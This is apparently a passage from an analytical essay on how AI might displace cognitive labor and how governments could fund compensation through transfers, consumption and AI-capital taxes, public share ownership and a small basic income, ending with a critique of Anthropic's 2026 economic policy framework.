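In the extreme scenario, restoring cognitive workers' income to what it would have been without AI would take a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. The gain in GDP is almost three times the cognitive workers' loss, so it could cover the transfer. But Korinek and colleagues know of no precedent for transfers this large in response to technological change, and they note that people who lost work to Chinese imports mostly went uncompensated.

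Alex Tabarrok, an economist who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Cowen, is more optimistic. In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, he calculates how large a transfer would keep workers' total income where it would have been without AI. In his most dramatic case, AI displaces three quarters of labor income and labor's share of GDP falls to 22.9 percent, but the economy grows by 10 percent a year for ten years instead of 2 percent. GDP is then 2.13 times what it would have been without AI. Workers would need 28.2 percent of it to earn as much as they would have without AI, so a transfer of 5.3 percent of GDP would make up the difference.

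The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on very fast growth. With the same labor share and 5 percent annual growth, the transfer would have to be 22 percent of GDP. The result also depends on how quickly labor's share falls. If it fell to 22.9 percent within four years, the transfer needed at that point would be 21 percent of GDP even with 10 percent growth.

AI could also displace many workers without making the economy much richer. Korinek and colleagues combine the AI capabilities of the substantial scenario with the job disruption of the extreme one, and assume that capital grows slowly. GDP is then 7.2 percent higher than without AI, and compensating cognitive workers would use up 84 percent of the gain.

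Tabarrok's figure also treats labor as one group. By that standard, the extreme scenario requires no compensation, because total labor income hardly changes. But cognitive workers lose almost a third of their income in that scenario, and other workers' gains do not make up for their loss.

Tabarrok (2026) acknowledges this limit and responds to the 9 percent figure in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*. He argues that much of the adjustment can happen as accountants retire and young people choose nursing over accounting, and that lower taxes on labor could provide some of the compensation. He cites as precedents US unemployment benefits, which reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and the roughly 5 percent of GDP that Britain paid slaveowners after abolishing slavery.

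He concedes that retirement and new entrants would not help much by 2030, when the extreme scenario's losses occur. Both precedents were temporary and well below 9 percent of GDP, and the British one compensated property owners rather than people who had lost their livelihoods. Tabarrok also extends the three scenarios to ten years and finds that only the modest one requires a transfer to labor as a whole. But this extension takes the model past the date at which Korinek and colleagues chose to stop, and it still assumes that robots do not take over physical work.

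### Jobs so far

Overall employment in the United States has held up, and the clearest signs of change are among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analyze ADP payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. Employment in their sample rose by about 6 percent from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026. It rose by 4 percent even in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, so they see no widespread job losses.

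Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 is about 0.81). The gap was 15 percent a year earlier, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the change shows up in employment, not in base pay. Job losses begin in much the same way in Korinek's scenario model, where wages adjust slowly and firms first shrink by not replacing people who quit. But the model does not distinguish workers by age, so it cannot explain why the young are affected most.

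Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. But it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which makes expensive credit a less likely explanation, and it appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

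In *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues find that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. But fewer contracts have ended too, and total employment is not significantly different at firms that use AI intensively than at other firms. As in the United States, the first changes appear more in hiring than in total employment. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls it premature to conclude that AI is harming particular groups of workers.

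Small effects in 2026 are consistent with all three of Korinek's scenarios, because the scenarios share a starting point. Korinek and colleagues estimate from Claude usage that AI can do or assist with 14 percent of all work. They estimate from a Census Bureau survey of firms that people use it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all work, which is too little to move national statistics much. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. Even in 2030, the modest scenario adds only a tenth of a percentage point to unemployment, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

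Labor's share of income is not yet a reliable signal either. It reached a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*. That figure is not directly comparable with the scenarios from Korinek and colleagues, which start from a conventional 60 percent, though it appears to fall between their substantial and extreme scenarios. The share was also already falling.

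Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how quickly AI's capabilities improve, how quickly its use spreads and how much it raises productivity. The paper adds a fourth measure, the time displaced workers take to find new jobs. On the assumed paths, AI would do about 1.9 percent of all work by mid-2027 in the modest scenario and 4.5 percent in the extreme one. A year later, the figures would be about 2.6 and 12 percent. These differences should be visible before the full effect on jobs, and a recession would be less likely to hide them than to hide a difference in unemployment.

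## How citizens could be paid when wages fall

A government that wanted to compensate workers would need new revenue just as its main source, the tax on pay, was shrinking. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider two stages and where the money could come from in each. In the first, labor loses most of its value but people still consume most of what the economy produces, and the main tax moves from labor to consumption. In the second, autonomous AI systems use a growing share of output for purposes other than human consumption, and the main tax moves to AI capital.

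### From taxing pay to taxing spending

Suppose capital receives a share α of income and labor receives the rest. Let ε measure how strongly people cut their hours when a tax lowers their take-home pay. A higher tax rate takes more of each dollar earned, but people then earn fewer dollars. The most that a labor tax can raise, as a share of output, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

If ε is 0.5, a labor tax can raise at most about 46 percent of output when capital receives 40 percent of income, and under 10 percent when capital receives 90 percent. American governments now collect about 25 percent of GDP in taxes. By this formula, no labor tax rate could raise that share of GDP once labor's share of income fell below about 29 percent. Labor tax revenue in dollars could still grow if AI made the economy much larger.

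A consumption tax can raise more because it also taxes existing wealth. If a household has $100,000 in savings and the government introduces a 25 percent sales tax, the savings buy only $80,000 worth of goods, as if the government had taken 20 percent of the account. In general, a constant consumption tax at rate t has the same effect as a tax of t/(1 + t) on both labor income and existing wealth.

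A consumption tax does not discourage saving. It takes the same fraction of what people buy this year and next year, so someone who saves now and spends later still earns the full return. By contrast, a tax on the normal return to capital reduces the reward for saving. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, replacing such a tax with a higher consumption tax is a Pareto improvement. An open levy on all wealth would have similar advantages, but it would look like expropriation, and investors would fear another one.

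If labor earned nothing, a very high consumption tax, with the revenue paid back in equal transfers, could give everyone nearly the same consumption without reducing investment. In practice, people would evade the tax or do more household work themselves. For example, the tax would make dishwashers more expensive, so more people would wash dishes by hand, which is untaxed. Korinek and Lockwood therefore expect that governments may have to tax some goods more than others and lightly tax the normal return to capital.

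Governments can also tax rents heavily without discouraging investment. Besides land rents, Korinek and Lockwood's examples include monopoly profits and income from radio spectrum, satellite orbits and datasets that nobody can replicate. Separating rents from other capital income becomes more useful as capital's share of income grows, but it is difficult. If nine of ten AI ventures fail, the large profit from the tenth may be only enough to make funding all ten worthwhile for investors.

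### Taxing AI capital

A consumption tax raises nothing from wealth that nobody consumes. Korinek and Lockwood consider an extreme case in which one AI entity owns all capital. The entity could represent AI systems that accumulate resources for their own goals, or a few owners who already have everything they want and reinvest the rest. The government cannot tax the resources that the entity spends on its own goals. It taxes the remainder, and people live on the revenue.

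The best tax rate in this model is 1 − β, where β is the weight people give to next year's well-being relative to this year's. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4 percent. The tax applies to all remaining capital, including that year's growth. If capital would otherwise grow from 100 to 120, the government takes 4.8, almost a quarter of the growth.

Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting, because taking more now leaves less to grow. Faster growth increases the reward for waiting, but it also makes people richer later, when an extra dollar means less to them. With the utility function they choose, these two effects cancel, and the best rate depends only on impatience. Under another standard assumption about utility, and with capital growing by 20 percent a year before tax, the best rate is about 11 percent, so the 4 percent is more an illustration than a recommendation. The model also assumes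 that an entity owning all the capital in the economy would pay its taxes.

### Which proposals fit which stage

Korinek and Lockwood use this reasoning to sort proposals that are already in circulation:

| Proposal | How it works | When it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign wealth fund | The government invests in AI companies for the public | Before labor fades |
| Universal basic capital | Every citizen owns shares in AI companies | Before labor fades |
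| Windfall clause | A company promises in advance to share exceptional profits | Before labor fades |
| Token tax on consumers | People pay tax on the AI output they use privately | First stage |
| Robot or compute tax | Owners pay tax on robots or computing hardware | Mainly second stage |

AI companies measure use in tokens, which are small units of text. A tax on the tokens a person uses to plan a holiday is a tax on consumption. If a drug company had to pay it too, research would become more expensive, so Korinek and Lockwood would exempt businesses, as value-added taxes do. For the same reason, they would mostly save taxes on robots and computing hardware for the second stage.

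The exemption would suit Anthropic, Korinek's employer. More than 80 percent of its revenue comes from customers who connect their own software to its models, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI. But Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees made the argument against taxing business inputs in 1971, long before the AI industry existed. The heavy taxes on rents that Korinek and Lockwood favor could also cost a successful AI company a great deal.

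With public ownership of shares, nobody has to forecast how far AI will go. The shares pay most if AI replaces most labor, which is when labor taxes bring in least. If AI disappoints, they earn little, but fewer people need compensation. Many people lack this protection today. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) cites a 2019 survey in which 47 percent of American families owned no shares, even indirectly. A public fund that buys at market prices gets this protection but no discount, because the price already includes the profits investors expect from AI.

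A government could also try to keep wages up. In their 2025 work on steering technological progress, Korinek and Stiglitz propose taxing technologies that displace labor, so that companies develop more tools that make workers productive. Such a tax reduces output, because firms give up some machines that would have produced more. The loss grows roughly with the square of the tax rate, so a small tax does little damage, while doubling it does about four times as much. Some steering is therefore worthwhile whenever redistribution is itself costly. A robot tax could make sense for this purpose even when it would be a poor way to raise revenue.

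However, steering does not solve the long-run problem. Korinek (2026) warned in *Transformative AI*, a June keynote at the Bank of England, that steering becomes less powerful and less desirable as labor's role declines. Once that role has declined, Korinek and Lockwood would rather steer technology toward lowering the prices of what people consume.

### Whether people should have to work for transfers

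Korinek and Juelfs find that as machines improved, a planner who wanted the greatest total welfare would first release from work the people who produce little and dislike their jobs. The economy loses least from their absence, and they gain most from free time. Many welfare systems do the opposite and require poor people to work. Under the planner, people who enjoy their work enough would keep doing it, even if it no longer produced anything of value.

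Korinek and Juelfs see two possible justifications for a work requirement. A person's work may benefit others, for example through social ties or political stability, or people may underestimate what work does for them, such as giving structure to their days. Enjoyment alone does not justify a requirement, because people already consider it when they decide whether to work. The right subsidy for work equals the value of the benefits they overlook, both to others and to themselves. It can be negative, since commuters congest the roads and people who work for status make others feel lower in status.

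Korinek and Juelfs cite research finding that losing a job harms people's health, family life and even their children's education, but that retirement on average makes people happier. They attribute the difference to social context, because society treats retirement as earned. This is plausible, but many retirees also chose when to stop, and their experience may be a poor guide to how a 25-year-old with no career ahead would feel.

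Korinek and Juelfs conclude that if labor becomes economically redundant, transfers should eventually come without work requirements. They accept that people raised to value hard work may need a generation to adjust, and that governments may want to support jobs for those who want them in the meantime. Their analysis also suggests that a person who disliked her job could be fully compensated with less than her old wage, while a person who loved it may need more.

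### A basic income that starts small

A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, whether or not they work. Korinek does not want a large one yet. When he and Juelfs wrote, $1,000 a month for every American would have used up almost all federal revenue, and existing programs direct money more precisely to people who need it. They propose starting with a modest payment that grows in line with the part of national income that does not go to labor.

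In *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future*, a statement to a US Senate forum, Korinek (2023) called this a "seed UBI". Its first purpose is to build the system for paying everyone. Building it takes time, and the system would also be useful in a natural disaster or a financial crisis. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also recommends linking a basic income to something like total output or capital. No country has made a universal basic income permanent, although trials generally find that such payments do little to discourage work.

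Linking the payment to non-labor income may not make it grow fast enough. If it starts at 2 percent of that income, the program pays out 0.8 in an economy of 100 in which capital receives 40. In the extreme scenario for 2030, capital income rises to about 73 and the payout to about 1.5, or roughly 1 percent of GDP, while compensating cognitive workers would cost about 9 percent of GDP. If the economy grew by 18 percent a year, as in Korinek and Suh's AGI simulations, the payout would double about every four years. In a slower disruption, lawmakers would also have to raise the percentage. In his Senate statement, Korinek recommended adjusting benefits to the pace of automation but did not give a formula.

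### Who would keep paying

Korinek and Lockwood's planner cares equally about everyone's welfare. Real governments also respond to people who can help or hurt them, and workers have long been able to do both. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, traces this power to industrialization. Factories brought workers together where they could strike, and states came to need ordinary citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. If machines can do the work, a strike does employers little harm. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, another forum post, argues that power is then at stake as well as income, because people could become poor just as they lose their means of resisting.

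Korinek and Lockwood's sequence of taxes could make this worse. When citizens live on transfers, a tax on their spending mostly takes back money the government gave them, so the net revenue comes from the owners of wealth. In the second stage, the revenue comes directly from AI capital. The government would then depend little on what its citizens earn, like the oil states that Cowen described.

In *AI's Economic Peril*, Bell and Korinek (2023) describe a feedback loop in which inequality weakens democracy and a weaker democracy does less about inequality. In a summary for Brookings, *AI's economic peril to democracy*, Bell and Korinek (2024) recommend stronger unions, antitrust enforcement, limits on the political influence of the wealthy and more direct public say over budgets. These measures are most useful before wages collapse, because unions would lose much of their strength if employers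 no longer needed labor, and the other measures need a government still willing to act against rich interests.

Korinek says less about what would happen afterward. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, he writes that a "small sliver" of the rapidly growing output could compensate workers, but that doing so may face "significant political economy challenges". His Bank of England slides list basic income and basic capital as possible responses, and the distribution of "meaning & agency" as a further concern. He doesn't explain there who would enact or protect the transfers.

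Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, replace the benevolent planner with a state that serves capital owners. In their model, workers may revolt, and if they succeed, they take the owners' capital forever. Automation makes revolt more tempting because workers have less to lose and more to seize. The state can limit automation, pay for public goods that rebels would lose, or use repression. Repression costs a fixed share of output, while the payments needed to prevent a revolt grow with automation. Unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive, the state eventually chooses repression. In one extension, the country starts as a democracy, and owners become more willing to support a coup as capital accumulates.

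The result depends on these assumptions about costs, and governments have done both in the past. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the Mexican state repressed miners who feared displacement, while American authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate workers.

The model also conflicts with Korinek's argument that growth makes transfers cheap. He assumes that workers need only recover their lost income, which becomes a smaller share of the economy as it grows. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the reward for revolt rises with capital income, so preventing revolt costs more as owners grow richer. Korinek's transfers would be enough if people compared their income with what they used to earn, but might not be if they compared it with what the owners have.

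One reply to the argument about lost leverage is that citizens could still vote. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, argues that growth and democratic governments' capacity to respond may soften the effects of AI. Social Security offers some support for this reply, since it has lasted for decades even though pensioners cannot strike. But pensioners have allies among younger workers, who pay for the program and expect to use it one day. No democracy has had to support most of its voters with such payments while needing no one's labor.

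Early public ownership could help because taking away people's shares may be harder politically than cutting a payment in the next budget. Citizens would also acquire the shares while employers still needed their labor. But ownership is secure only if courts enforce it, and it would offer little protection after a coup.

### Anthropic's plan

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published an economic policy framework that cites three of Korinek's papers. The company has an obvious interest in the subject, since it would pay some of the taxes under discussion. Its proposals for the United States depend mainly on the unemployment rate:

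| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, partly funded with shares in AI companies; wage insurance; training |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically; rules to slow displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support; new taxes and ways to share income |

The investment accounts resemble universal basic capital. Anthropic wants to start them early because they need time to grow, and acknowledges that they would not help people who lose their jobs soon. It would support rules to slow the displacement of workers only if they applied to every company, since a firm that slowed alone would lose business to its rivals.

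For the most severe case, Anthropic lists consumption taxes, higher capital gains taxes, levies on AI use, basic income and sovereign wealth funds, but does not yet advocate any of them. The list does not distinguish between consumer and business use of AI, a distinction central to Korinek and Lockwood's analysis.

Unemployment is also an unreliable trigger for a government response. In Korinek's extreme scenario, if wages adjusted immediately, cognitive workers would take a large pay cut but few would be unemployed. That economy would stay in Anthropic's mildest category if judged by unemployment alone. Anthropic also advises governments to watch wages and labor's share of income, but it does not say what level of either should trigger a response.

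Anthropic writes that it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share", but doesn't name an amount. The Windfall Trust suggested that sharing equity with the public when Anthropic sells stock would help show whether the framework is a credible commitment or just talk. It pointed out that Anthropic had not promised to do this.
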